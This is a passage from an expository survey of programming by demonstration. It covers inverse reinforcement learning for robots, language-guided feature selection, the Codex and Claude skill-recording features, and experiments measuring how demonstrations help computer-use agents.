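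FlashFill's inclusion in Excel doesn't show how many people use it or whether they get the right results. John Walkenbach, who writes textbooks about Excel, called it a great concept but warned that it could produce "lots of bad data", because people might not notice the exceptions unless they checked very carefully. Lau saw the same problem with CoScripter, where few people watched closely enough to notice that a script had gone wrong.

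## Robots that infer goals from demonstrations

The systems described so far turn a demonstration into steps to repeat. Many robotics researchers instead try to infer what the person wanted and let the robot plan its own steps. This suits physical tasks because the robot's surroundings change. The movements a robot recorded today for carrying a cup across a table may not work tomorrow, when the other objects are in different places.

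The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and the robot learns to act to get a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with behaviour cloning, in which the robot learns to copy the person's actions directly.

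### Many goals explain the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell describe a key difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour, which they call degeneracy. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour the best choice. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere gives every behaviour the same score, so the demonstrated one is as good as any other. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a preference-ordering bias applied to goals instead of procedures.

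People also don't always behave in the best way for their own goals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that people are more likely to take a better path but not certain to. In the form that researchers now commonly use, the model is:

P(path) = exp(b × w·f(path)) ÷ the sum of exp(b × w·f) over every path the person could have taken

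Here f lists the features of a path, w gives each feature a weight, and w·f is the path's score, the weighted sum of its features. b measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring paths. If b is 0, they choose at random. b and w affect the probability only through their product, so doubling b has the same effect as doubling every weight.

### Carrying a cup past a laptop

Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The path has two features. The first is 1 if the cup stays far from a laptop and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it stays far from the edge of the table and 0 otherwise. The person could have guided the arm near both hazards (0, 0) but keeps it far from both (1, 1). Let b be 1.

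If the person cares only about the laptop, the weights are (1, 0), and the probability of the path they took is e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73. The probability is the same if they care only about the edge, with weights (0, 1), or equally about both, with weights (0.5, 0.5). The robot therefore learns nothing about which feature matters, however often the person repeats the demonstration.

In another scene, the laptop is in the way, and the person has to pass close either to it or to the edge. They keep away from the laptop (1, 0) rather than the edge (0, 1). If the three weightings were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now:

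| Weights (laptop, edge) | Probability of the choice when both hazards are avoidable | Probability of the choice when only one is | Probability of the weights after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from dividing each number in the previous column by that column's sum, 1.5. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this way of combining prior knowledge with a person's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. As with FlashFill's distinguishing inputs, a scene helps tell the candidate reward functions apart when they lead to different actions.

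One such choice leaves a lot of doubt. If the person made the same choice five times, the probability of (1, 0) would rise to 0.86. Even if the demonstrator were very reliable, with a very large b, a single choice would leave (0.5, 0.5) with a probability of about a third, because someone who cares equally about both hazards has to pick one of them.

The result also depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose the scene where they avoided both hazards also had paths that avoided only one. The same demonstration would then slightly favour the equal weights, giving them a probability of 0.35 and the other two 0.33 each. A real arm can follow infinitely many paths, so programs have to estimate the sum in the formula from a sample of them.

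The ambiguity does no harm as long as every remaining goal leads to the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), show that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. In the example, all three weightings lead the robot to avoid both hazards when it can. It needs to know which weighting is right only when avoiding one hazard means encountering the other.

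### Using language to choose the features

The cup example has two features, but a robot's sensors supply many more, any of which might fit a demonstration by chance, like the bar's midpoints, which Metamouse wrongly treated as a constraint. Several groups now use a language model to select the features that matter. A few words from the user create a bias for one task, as Turvy's hints did.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses language to clarify what a demonstration means. Someone steers a four-legged robot called Spot to pick up an orange and bring it to a person. The demonstration could mean "pick up an object", "pick up an orange" or "give the person an orange". The user adds a description such as "bring me a fruit". A language model then selects the relevant objects, and the system blanks out everything else in the robot's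 camera image. The robot learns by copying actions, not by inverse reinforcement learning, but both approaches face the same uncertainty about which features matter.

In simulated tasks, GPT-4 had to choose which of 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures were relevant to requests such as picking up "something to drink water out of". Eighteen people did the same task both from scratch and by correcting GPT-4's list, which took significantly less time. Robots trained with GPT-4's own choices performed about as well as those trained with people's. The conditions were favourable because the simulator identified every object correctly and all the relevant features had names. Peng and colleagues note that features such as relative position are harder to put into words. With the real Spot robot, most failures occurred because the software that labels objects couldn't describe an object properly.

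*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward functions. A robot arm delivers a mug across a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. Nineteen numbers describe the scene at each moment. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o should mark as relevant only the numbers that give the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. During training, the system adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalizes the reward function if its score changes, which trains it to ignore them.

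A simpler method is to set the unmarked numbers to zero. This worked well when the marks were correct but poorly when they came from GPT-4o, because a wrong mark removed information the robot needed. A penalty only makes the reward function less likely to use a feature, so evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty. Lau and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for SMARTedit.

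Hwang and colleagues tested the method with simulated people who might want the robot to approach, avoid or ignore each of five things, such as the laptop or the person's face. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one that ignores everything. They measured how often the learned reward function identified the better of two new paths. An earlier method, which received the same instructions but no marks, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. The abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum and the results section gives it as the average, so the typical reduction is unclear.

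An instruction can be ambiguous too. If the user says only "Stay away", the system has GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the laptop suggests what the user meant. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, although only one object mattered in each case. This also made the marks more accurate:

| Instruction used to choose the relevant numbers | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
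|---|---|---|
| Vague ("Stay away") | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

The robot judged paths for new preferences better with the completed instructions than with the vague ones. But Hwang and colleagues trained it on the most accurate of five sets of completions. In real use, no one would know which set was the most accurate, so this result is probably optimistic.

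The study also included 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, who moved a real arm by hand. When the robot chose a path for a new preference, its shortfall from the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. This is good evidence that the method works on real movements, but people with less practice may give less consistent demonstrations.

### What a goal adds, and what it risks

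The main advantage of a goal is that it can apply where nobody has given a demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. The researchers assumed that all the drivers weighed the same 22 features, such as road type and the number of left turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given only where each began and ended.

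On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The improvement is modest, but the weights can be used to predict a route to any destination, whereas a recorded route is useful only for repeating the same trip.

However, a program that infers goals needs a description of its options. Ziebart and colleagues supplied a map with more than 300,000 stretches of road, whereas a macro recorder needs no map because it doesn't plan. Someone also has to provide the right features. If drivers avoid a street because of its potholes, but road condition isn't one of the features, the program may attribute their choice to the speed limit.

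A wrong goal can also lead to actions that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the robot with the cup has concluded that it only needs to keep away from the laptop. If the laptop is later moved to the middle of the table, the robot will carry the cup along the table's edge, because that path is farthest from the laptop, even though the person avoided the edge whenever they could. A robot that replayed the original movements might hit the laptop, but it would not take a new route along the edge. Better planning makes this worse, because the robot becomes better at finding unusual ways to satisfy the wrong goal.

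A procedure also preserves choices that a simple goal leaves out. If the person always puts the cup down before opening a door, replaying the steps keeps this habit even if nobody knows the reason. A robot that plans for itself will drop the habit unless its reward function favours it. A user can also read a procedure before running it, as in SmallStar, but can't tell from a list of weights what the robot will do without working out the consequences in a particular scene.

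### Finding and correcting a wrong goal

Demonstrations can mislead a robot even when the person knows what they want. Someone moving a cup, for example, may find it hard to keep it upright, avoid obstacles and watch its distance from a laptop all at once. If that distance varies between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, account for this by giving each feature its own value of b, which represents how reliably the demonstrations reflect the person's preference about that feature. If b is zero for the distance to the laptop, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever weight that distance has, so the robot can't infer the weight from them.

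One system measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either pursue the feature or ignore it. If a feature seems neglected, the robot names it, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. The system could probably still miss a neglected feature that never had a chance to vary. If the laptop were always at the far end of the table, its distance would look like something the person had carefully controlled.

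Twelve people tried three ways of being asked for more demonstrations with a real arm:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in the quality of the learned goal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Carried out the task as it had learned it | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

These changes are small on a quality scale of 0 to 1, but the difference between naming the feature and either alternative was statistically significant. Watching the robot was no better than no guidance. This suggests that people find it hard to work out from a robot's behaviour which part of its goal is wrong, even after a reminder of everything it should take into account. However, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the correct feature every time, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if it named the wrong one. The learning program also gave more weight to the named feature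 in the new demonstrations, so the gain comes from the explanation and this weighting together.

Users can also correct the features in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX. When a user writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX uses GPT-4o to add the laptop to the features, broaden it to all electronics and remove an irrelevant bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43.

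Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both of these alternatives for understanding what they meant, though not for ease of use. The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and each covered a whole category, such as electronics, flammable objects or fragile objects, so broadening "laptop" to "electronics" was always right. If someone wanted to keep the cup away from one borrowed laptop but didn't mind it near an old calculator, the robot would take needless detours.

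According to the FLEX paper, the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but not for personal or surprising ones. FLEX also can't use a correction such as "stay even further away" to increase a feature's weight, because it treats words only as evidence of which features matter. The user would have to give another demonstration to show how much further.

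## Codex and Claude: skills written from one recording

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, two widely used computer-use agents, fall between a macro recorder, which repeats the user's actions, and a robot that infers a goal and plans its own actions. After a user records a task, the language model writes instructions for it in English. Each time the user wants the task done again, the model reads these instructions and works out the individual actions.

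Anthropic added the first of these features, "Record a workflow", to its Chrome browser extension on 18 December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). As *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains, the user clicks a record icon, does the task, stops the recording and saves the workflow as a shortcut. She can later run the shortcut by typing "/", edit it, or schedule it.

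OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes. It works only on Macs and needs Computer Use, the feature that lets Codex operate other programs. At launch it was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. It began in the Codex app but now also works in ChatGPT Work, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*.

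Anthropic's "Record a skill" followed on 21 July 2026, the date of Sood's (2026) report, *Forget prompts*. It is part of Cowork, the section of the Claude desktop app where Claude carries out tasks, and available to Mac users on three of the paid plans. The earlier browser recorder still exists, but only in what Anthropic now calls the classic side panel.

### What the recording contains

With "Record a skill", the user sends Claude a video of her screen and her clicks, typing and voice. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* gives a limit of about ten minutes for the recording. After Claude reviews the recording, Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots but not the video or audio.

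OpenAI's *Record & Replay* guide says only that Codex observes the actions and window content it needs to learn the task. Vaughan (2026), a commentator who relies partly on other people's articles, writes in *MCP as Observation Layer* that Codex uses the Mac's accessibility interface, through which programs report the names and types of their buttons, menus and fields. If so, the recording would contain a click on the "Submit" button in the expenses window, not just a screen position.

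Eager got similar information from HyperCard, but the accessibility interface covers many more programs. Vaughan notes, however, that the interface may miss dragging and that some programs don't label their controls. If a user drags a receipt onto a form, Codex might have to work out from other evidence which file she attached. Vaughan also reports a 30-minute limit on recordings, whereas OpenAI's guide says that recording continues until the user stops it.

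The two features also seem to differ in whether they use speech. *How to create skills using screen recordings*, from the newsletter Verses Over Variables, says that Codex leaves out narration. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a microphone. It advises users to tell Codex before recording what their goal is and which inputs might vary. Anthropic recommends talking throughout the recording, because Claude can't see why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options.

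Narration is most useful when it includes such reasons, as in the study of football tactics. In the discussion below OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Record & Replay*, one user wrote that people often say little more than "I click here and then there". That adds almost nothing to a recording of the clicks.

### Filing one expense

Both OpenAI and Tom's Guide suggest expense reports as a task to record. Suppose a user wants to claim a taxi ride as an expense. She opens the newest PDF in her Downloads folder, a receipt for a $40 fare and an $8 tip. On her company's expense site she clicks "New expense", types "June taxi" as the title, chooses the category "Travel" and enters $40. She leaves the project code blank, attaches the receipt and clicks "Submit".

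The model writes its instructions in a skill file. The file begins with a name and a description, and the rest, according to OpenAI, explains what inputs the skill needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. For the taxi claim, the model might write:

```text
---
name: file-expense
description: Files a claim on the company expense site.
  Use when the user wants to claim for a receipt.
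---
Input: the receipt to claim for.
```

1. Open the expense site and click "New expense".
2. For the title, enter the month and the type of expense.
3. Choose the category "Travel".
4. Enter the first amount on the receipt.
5. Leave the project code blank.
6. Attach the receipt and click "Submit".

Check: the claim appears in the list as "Submitted".
```

This draft already improves on a macro, which would file the same taxi receipt every time. The model can infer from one example that the receipt will change, because it has general knowledge about expenses. It can probably also infer that the $40 came from the receipt, although the user typed it. Turvy, which had no such knowledge, took Kate's typed "88" for a constant.

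But general knowledge doesn't settle which amount the user meant. Her employer might not pay for tips, or it might pay no more than $40 per claim. Her next receipt is for a lunch that cost $30, plus $2.40 tax and a $6 tip. Four readings of the first recording would give four different claims:

| Reading | Taxi | Lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter $40 | $40 | $40.00 |
| Enter the first amount on the receipt | $40 | $30.00 |
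| Enter the total without the tip | $40 | $32.40 |
| Enter the total, up to a limit of $40 | $40 | $38.40 |

The model can rule out the first reading, since hardly anyone claims the same amount for everything. The other three depend on the employer's rules, which the model has no access to. If the user had said "we can't claim tips" while recording, Claude would have had the information. With Codex, she could have put this in her opening prompt. Otherwise she has to notice that step 4 is wrong and correct it.

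Most of the other steps are ambiguous too:

| What the user did | What she might have meant | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the newest PDF | Use the newest PDF, or whichever receipt she supplies | Her opening prompt, or the file she gives the agent next time |
| Typed "June taxi" | Follow a fixed naming convention, or write any clear title | An edit that states the convention |
| Chose "Travel" | Use "Travel" for every claim, or only for journeys | The model's general knowledge, unless the company has unusual categories |
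| Left the project code blank | Always leave it blank, or do so when the trip has no project | Narration |
| Filed one receipt | File one each time, or every unclaimed receipt | Her request next time |
| Clicked "Submit" | Submit without asking, or let her check first | An instruction to ask for approval |

The draft takes the category and the blank project code literally, so it would file the lunch under "Travel". A more capable model might write "choose the category that matches the receipt" instead. But no model can learn from this recording that claims over $75 need a manager's name, because the taxi cost less. OpenAI advises users to add such decision points, along with naming conventions and default values, after Codex drafts the skill.

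The choice of example also matters. Both companies tell users to keep sensitive information out of a recording, and OpenAI adds that the inputs should still be realistic. If the user tried to protect her privacy by inventing a receipt that showed only a total, the recording would not show that she normally leaves out the tip.

### Reviewing the draft

Claude shows the new skill on a card with the buttons "Save" and "Dismiss". The user can expand the "Content" section to read the instructions, but Anthropic's guide doesn't describe this as a required step. She can edit the skill after saving it. When she works on a skill with Claude in chat, she can also highlight a passage and type the change she wants. OpenAI calls its skills inspectable and editable, and the user can ask Codex to refine the draft.

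SmallStar's menus offered only a few ways to choose an object, whereas a skill file can contain any rule the user can put into words. She could write "use the receipt with the earliest date that I haven't claimed yet", which SmallStar couldn't express. But the menus also showed people the alternatives. The line "Enter the first amount on the receipt" in the skill file doesn't show that the model chose this reading over two other plausible ones.

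Peridot asked the designer to confirm its guesses, but neither guide describes the model asking about doubtful inferences before it drafts the skill. Codex and Claude can ask questions in conversation, so the user could request this herself. It would probably be worth doing, since far more people in the FlashProg study answered questions than browsed programs. A skill file is easier to read than those programs, but the user still has to imagine a lunch receipt to see what is wrong with step 4.

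The user can also improve a skill by recording the task again. If the new recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill and identifies it on the card. A recording of the lunch claim, with $32.40 entered, would rule out the other three interpretations of the amount.

Unlike a version space, the skill file contains only the interpretation the model chose, not the others that fitted the first recording. Claude would have to recognize from the second recording that the old instruction was a mistake. It could instead conclude that lunches and taxis follow different rules, since "Enter the first amount for taxis and the total without the tip for lunches" fits both recordings. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude decides whether to correct an instruction or add an exception.

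### What the agent decides each time

To repeat the task, the user starts a new conversation and supplies whatever has changed, such as the new receipt. According to OpenAI, Codex then treats the skill as context and uses whichever tools are available, including Computer Use, browser actions and installed plugins. It doesn't have to repeat the recorded clicks.

This makes the agent more flexible. If the expense site moves the "New expense" button or renames it "Add claim", the model can probably still find it. Vaughan writes that Codex may also replace some recorded steps with a connector, a direct link to another service. He says a connector is generally more reliable than operating the screen but can change what the workflow does. For example, it might submit a claim without displaying the form's warning about a duplicate receipt.

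The agent may also decide whether to use the skill. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can use installed skills automatically when they are helpful, and Claude makes the same decision from a skill's name and description. This creates an ambiguity that macro users avoid by starting the macro themselves. If the user says "I need my money back for this", she might mean an expense claim or a refund from the shop. The recording showed how to file a claim but not which requests should lead to one, so that has to go in the description, which Anthropic limits to 200 characters.

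When a skill contains a vague instruction, the model decides what it means each time the skill runs. Told to "choose the appropriate category", it can put a taxi under "Travel" and a lunch under "Meals" without further teaching. But it might file a working lunch under "Meals" one month and "Client meetings" the next, and the user couldn't predict this from the file. Codex and Claude both use an open format for skills, so another model could also use the same file and interpret the instruction differently.

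The check at the end of a skill catches only the errors it tests for. In the example, a claim for $30 would appear as "Submitted" just as a claim for $32.40 would. Tom's Guide suggests a better safeguard in its prompt for expense reports, which tells ChatGPT to have the user check the amount, the category and the receipt. She can judge a concrete result more easily than a general instruction, though she still has to look carefully.

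Safety checks on the agent's actions serve a different purpose. When a user runs a skill in the newer Chrome side panel, Claude starts in "Automatically approve" mode, where it works continuously, reviews each action for safety and pauses when something needs the user's approval. A lunch in the wrong category is unlikely to look dangerous, so Claude could submit it without pausing.

### What the companies claim and what testers found

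OpenAI and Anthropic document the recording controls, the review steps and the contents of a skill, but give much less support for their claims about how well the features work. For example, Anthropic's release note says that Claude "learns to repeat" the recorded steps, and OpenAI says that Record & Replay works best when the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear. Neither company's guide gives a success rate or reports how often users have to correct a draft.

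Journalists have tried both features, though not in controlled tests. The writer for Tom's Guide was "blown away" by how easy Record & Replay was to use, and reports that it captured small preferences that would be hard to put into a prompt. She still recommends reviewing every skill before running it. When she teaches ChatGPT to sort files, she keeps the first few runs small, because a misplaced file is harder to fix than a wrong entry in a form. She doesn't report how many of her skills worked on new cases.

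The Rundown AI's *Automate Tasks With Claude's "Record a Skill" Feature* describes a failed trial of Claude. The testers recorded themselves uploading a large video to YouTube through Safari. Claude learned the steps and recommended using YouTube's API instead of the browser. The testers had Claude operate the computer instead, and the upload stalled. Safari didn't support the necessary actions, and the Chrome alternative couldn't handle such a large file. Claude failed to carry out the procedure rather than to infer it, since it had understood the task well enough to suggest a more suitable method.

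The Rundown AI also says that Claude can usually tell the real task from a wrong click or a short detour. If so, Claude tolerates careless demonstrations better than most earlier systems. But the article describes only one recording in detail, so it is weak evidence that Claude can usually do this.

The skill from this trial included rules to keep the video private, not to schedule a publication time, and to ask before moving the finished folder. The Rundown AI calls these useful guardrails, and they are cautious, since the user can easily publish a private video later. They may also be too general. A user might make one upload private only because it is a test, and a skill that turned this choice into a rule would keep her later videos private too.

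## Experiments with agents that are given demonstrations

OpenAI and Anthropic give no success rates for their recording features, but researchers have tested similar agents. In most of these experiments, agents complete more tasks when given a demonstration. The reason is harder to establish, because a recording can raise the success rate both by teaching an agent how to operate an unfamiliar program and by showing it what the user wants.

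### A bias that nobody wrote down

In most earlier systems, people wrote the bias that decided between generalizations. Myers ordered Peridot's rules, and SMARTedit's designers set the weights of its programs. A language model's bias comes from its training text, which makes some readings of a recording far more probable than others.

Suppose a user enters an invoice dated 5 May 2026 into a payment form as "05/05/2026". She may be putting the month first or the day first, and the recording fits both. If D is the recording and r is a reading of it, then:

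P(r | D) is proportional to P(D | r) × P(r)

Both readings would produce exactly this recording, so P(D | r) is the same for each, and the choice depends entirely on P(r), the probability of the reading before the demonstration. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but the formula describes the effect. If training has led the model to give "month first" a probability of 70% and "day first" 30%, the recording doesn't change those probabilities, and the model will probably write "enter the date with the month first".

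If she meant the day first, an invoice from 3 April will go in as 4 March. The form can't detect the error, because both are real dates. Day-first and month-first order give valid but different dates for 132 days of the year.

This bias has an advantage over a fixed list like Eager's because it changes with the context. If the invoice shows a London address and an amount in pounds, the model can switch to day-first dates without a rule about London. The bias also covers subjects that no system designer foresaw.

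A model's bias toward one date order is not stored as a number that a user or developer can read, and it may change when the company releases a new model. SMARTedit's designers, by contrast, could see that they had given the most weight to five-character search strings, and could change that weighting.

Such a learner would probably do well on familiar kinds of program and less well on unusual ones, and early evidence fits this. In *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* (2024), Li and Ellis tested whether language models could infer programs from examples, using programs that transform lists, edit text or draw pictures. Models with only general training were not effective. Further training on similar problems helped a great deal, but the improvement carried over poorly to different kinds of problem. Models have become much more capable since then, so current ones may do better.

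### The same recording in four layouts

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* reports an experiment on whether the layout of a recording affects what a model does with it. Claude Sonnet 4 had to edit presentations in Google Slides. It received a written request for each of 85 tasks, either alone or with a recording in one of four layouts. All four contained the same actions. The plainest was a numbered list of clicks and keystrokes. Another put the actions under headings that a program added, such as "Select title element" and "Apply bold formatting".

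The requests for 43 of the tasks were vague, such as "make this slide look more professional". The model tried each task three times with each layout, and a task counted as passed if at least two attempts succeeded:

| What the model received | Vague tasks passed, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| The request only | 33 |
| The request and a numbered list of actions | 37 |
| The same list, with the type of each action | 37 |
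| Actions grouped under headings | 39 |
| Grouped actions, with expected results and marked parameters | 39 |

The improvement from 33 to 39 was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the one from 33 to 37 was not. The paper therefore recommends grouping the actions. But the grouped layouts beat the plain list on only two of the vague tasks, which is too few to show that grouping is better. In one of those tasks, the model had to make a title and subtitle consistent. The plain list mixed actions on the title with actions on the subtitle, and the model confused them.

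The same six tasks improved with every layout. They included adding a blank slide at the end, adding a slide for questions, and duplicating a slide and changing its title. There is little doubt about what someone wants when they ask for a blank slide at the end, so the recording probably helped by showing how to do it.

The tests also couldn't show whether the model had understood a user's taste, because the checking program accepted any reasonable change when the request was vague. The model passed "look professional" on all three attempts without a demonstration, though it couldn't have known what this user considered professional. If she had demonstrated dark blue headings and the model had made them grey, it could still have passed.

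On the 42 tasks with precise requests, the recordings made no overall difference. But the model passed two of these tasks every time from the request alone and failed them every time with a recording, whatever the layout. The recordings contained positions or colours that didn't suit the task, and the model apparently made the familiar error of treating them as constants. Even the layout that marked some values as parameters did not prevent this.

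### Alloy: editing a graph of the task

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets the user correct the model's interpretation of a demonstration before the system acts on it, which nobody could do in the Google Slides experiment. Alloy records the user's clicks, typing and page visits, and GPT-4o turns them into a graph. Each node is a subtask, such as finding reviews of a phone, with written instructions for a separate agent that runs on GPT-4.1. The user can edit the instructions, add or delete nodes, and change the connections between them.

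A recording also doesn't show whether the order of the steps matters. Someone who looks up a phone's price and reviews has to do one of them first. Alloy initially connects such steps in the order the user did them. If neither step depends on the other, the user can reconnect them so that the agents work at the same time.

To reuse the graph, the user types what should change, for example that she wants to research a different phone. One agent replaces details such as the product's name with placeholders, and another fills them in from her request. As in SmallStar, the user identifies the variable herself after recording. The model has to find every place that depended on the old value.

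Twelve people between 20 and 24 years old each did three tasks: writing social media posts, planning a weekend trip, and collecting news about changes to US visa rules. They did one task by demonstration, one by building the graph by hand, and one by prompting a single agent. The table shows how many were satisfied with the first result:

| Task | Demonstration | Graph built by hand | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
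| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

These figures don't support the abstract's claim that demonstration outperformed both alternatives in capturing what users wanted. Building the graph by hand did slightly better than demonstration, and demonstration's whole advantage over prompting comes from the easiest task. On the two harder tasks, prompting succeeded six times out of eight and demonstration five times.

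People's ratings favour Alloy more clearly. On the harder tasks, they rated their overall experience 6.13 out of 7 with Alloy and 4.00 with prompting, and they felt more successful with Alloy. One participant said they already knew how to do the task and could simply teach it. That is a good reason to offer demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the agent inferred the right procedure.

All 12 participants then adapted their graph to a similar task within two attempts. The new task kept the same procedure but changed details such as the destination, which the participant named in the prompt. Participants tried this only with Alloy, so the study can't show whether a fresh prompt would have worked as well.

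Participants corrected some errors only after seeing the result. In one case, an agent used the wrong departure details for a trip, and the user then put the right ones into the instructions for that node in the graph. The graph was visible the whole time, but only two of the 12 participants noticed it changing while they demonstrated.

### A demonstration of the very same task

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, tests demonstrations on longer office tasks. The agent, UI-Mate-27B, receives a recording as a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a way to tell when it is complete, and descriptions of the actions. The agent sees all the goals but the detailed actions only for the current subtask. It moves on when the screen shows that the subtask is finished.

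The descriptions contain no screen coordinates, so the agent has to find each button itself. Its training included recordings that contradicted the screen or were unrelated to it. These were meant to teach the agent to follow the screen when the two conflict.

The report argues that demonstrations make an agent more consistent. A short request leaves out details such as which template to use or how to name a file. An agent may fill in these details differently each time, so it can succeed once and then fail at what looks like the same job. A recorded demonstration can settle them, provided the user wants them to stay the same.

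On 33 office tasks, one demonstration raised the agent's completion rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. On another set of 30 tasks, the average score rose from 40.3 to 65.8 out of 100. However, each of the 33 office demonstrations was a successful run of exactly the same task by a stronger agent, so it contained the right values as well as the right steps. Copying a constant that should have been a variable would not have caused an error.

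Even so, the agent failed nearly two-thirds of the time. It may have understood the demonstration and then clicked the wrong thing, which the success rate alone doesn't distinguish from misunderstanding.

The report also describes 45 tasks with recordings of people doing a related task. These tasks test generalization better, because the agent would have to work out which parts of the recording still apply. The improvement from 17.2% to 35.4% doesn't come from these tasks.

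### When the details change

*Work2Skill* (2026) includes a test with changed details. As with the commercial recorders, a model writes a skill file from a recording. While writing, the model can go back to any screenshot or part of the video, for example to check which button the user clicked. If something remains unclear, the model's instructions require it to add a check or an explicit limitation to the skill.

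The recordings cover 64 personal and office tasks from a benchmark called MyPCBench and 286 general computer tasks. Four models wrote skills and then used them. The researchers also changed each of the 64 tasks and had the agents reuse the original skills. For example, a flight booking got a new destination, date and seat preference. The table shows how many of the 64 tasks each model completed in full:

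| Model | Same task, no skill | Same task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The skills helped every model on the changed tasks, which is good evidence that the skills contain more than a list of values to copy. GPT-5.5 gained less on the changed tasks than on the original ones (6 instead of 16), but its score without a skill was also higher on the changed tasks, so it had less room to improve.

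In one task, the agent had to book a restaurant table for ten, look into three alternative restaurants and save two favourites before it confirmed the booking. The skill, made from a recording, included a warning to recheck fields that might reset when the agent moved between pages. With this skill, GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements and scored 100. With text that either of two earlier methods produced from the same recording, it completed the main booking but not the rest, and scored 55.

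How useful the skills are also depends on which model writes them from the recording. GPT-5.5 averaged 85.3 points on the original 64 tasks with skills it had written itself, 75.8 with skills that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings, and 74.7 without skills. These scores measure only how useful the skills were, so they don't show whether the smaller model misread the recordings or understood them but explained them badly.

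However, none of the models had to work out the user's purpose from the recording alone. The skill writer received the original written task along with the recording, and the agent received a written description of the changed task. If the user in the recording chose an aisle seat, the agent didn't need to decide whether she always wanted one, because the new request specified the seat. The people who made the recordings were carrying out assigned tasks rather than following their own habits.

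### Inferring the task without a description

In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the written description, so their system, which uses GPT-5.4, has to work out what people were doing from screenshots and input alone. It groups events into activities, assigns the activities to tasks, and describes each task's goals and steps. It can also separate overlapping tasks, such as when someone answers email in the middle of writing a report.

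GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged whether the system had inferred the assigned task from 38 recordings of people at work, by comparing its answers with labels it was not given. GPT-5.5 judged 36 answers correct, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 34 correct. This is much closer to a test of recovered intent than having a system complete a task from a written request. But the test is coarse, because a system can correctly infer that a user was filing an expense without inferring whether she leaves out the tip.

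The system was less accurate about individual steps, especially when people were correcting errors or searching for something. GPT-5.5 judged 67% of the step descriptions correct in those cases, compared with 80% where the work went smoothly. People corrected errors in 89% of the sessions, so this problem is common in ordinary recordings.

The system can describe a sequence of steps, a loop over a set of things, or a loop that continues until some condition holds. It doesn't try to infer "if" branches, which Jiang and colleagues leave out because a recording contains only the path the user took. A stronger model can guess a likely condition, but its guess would come from general knowledge, not from the recording.

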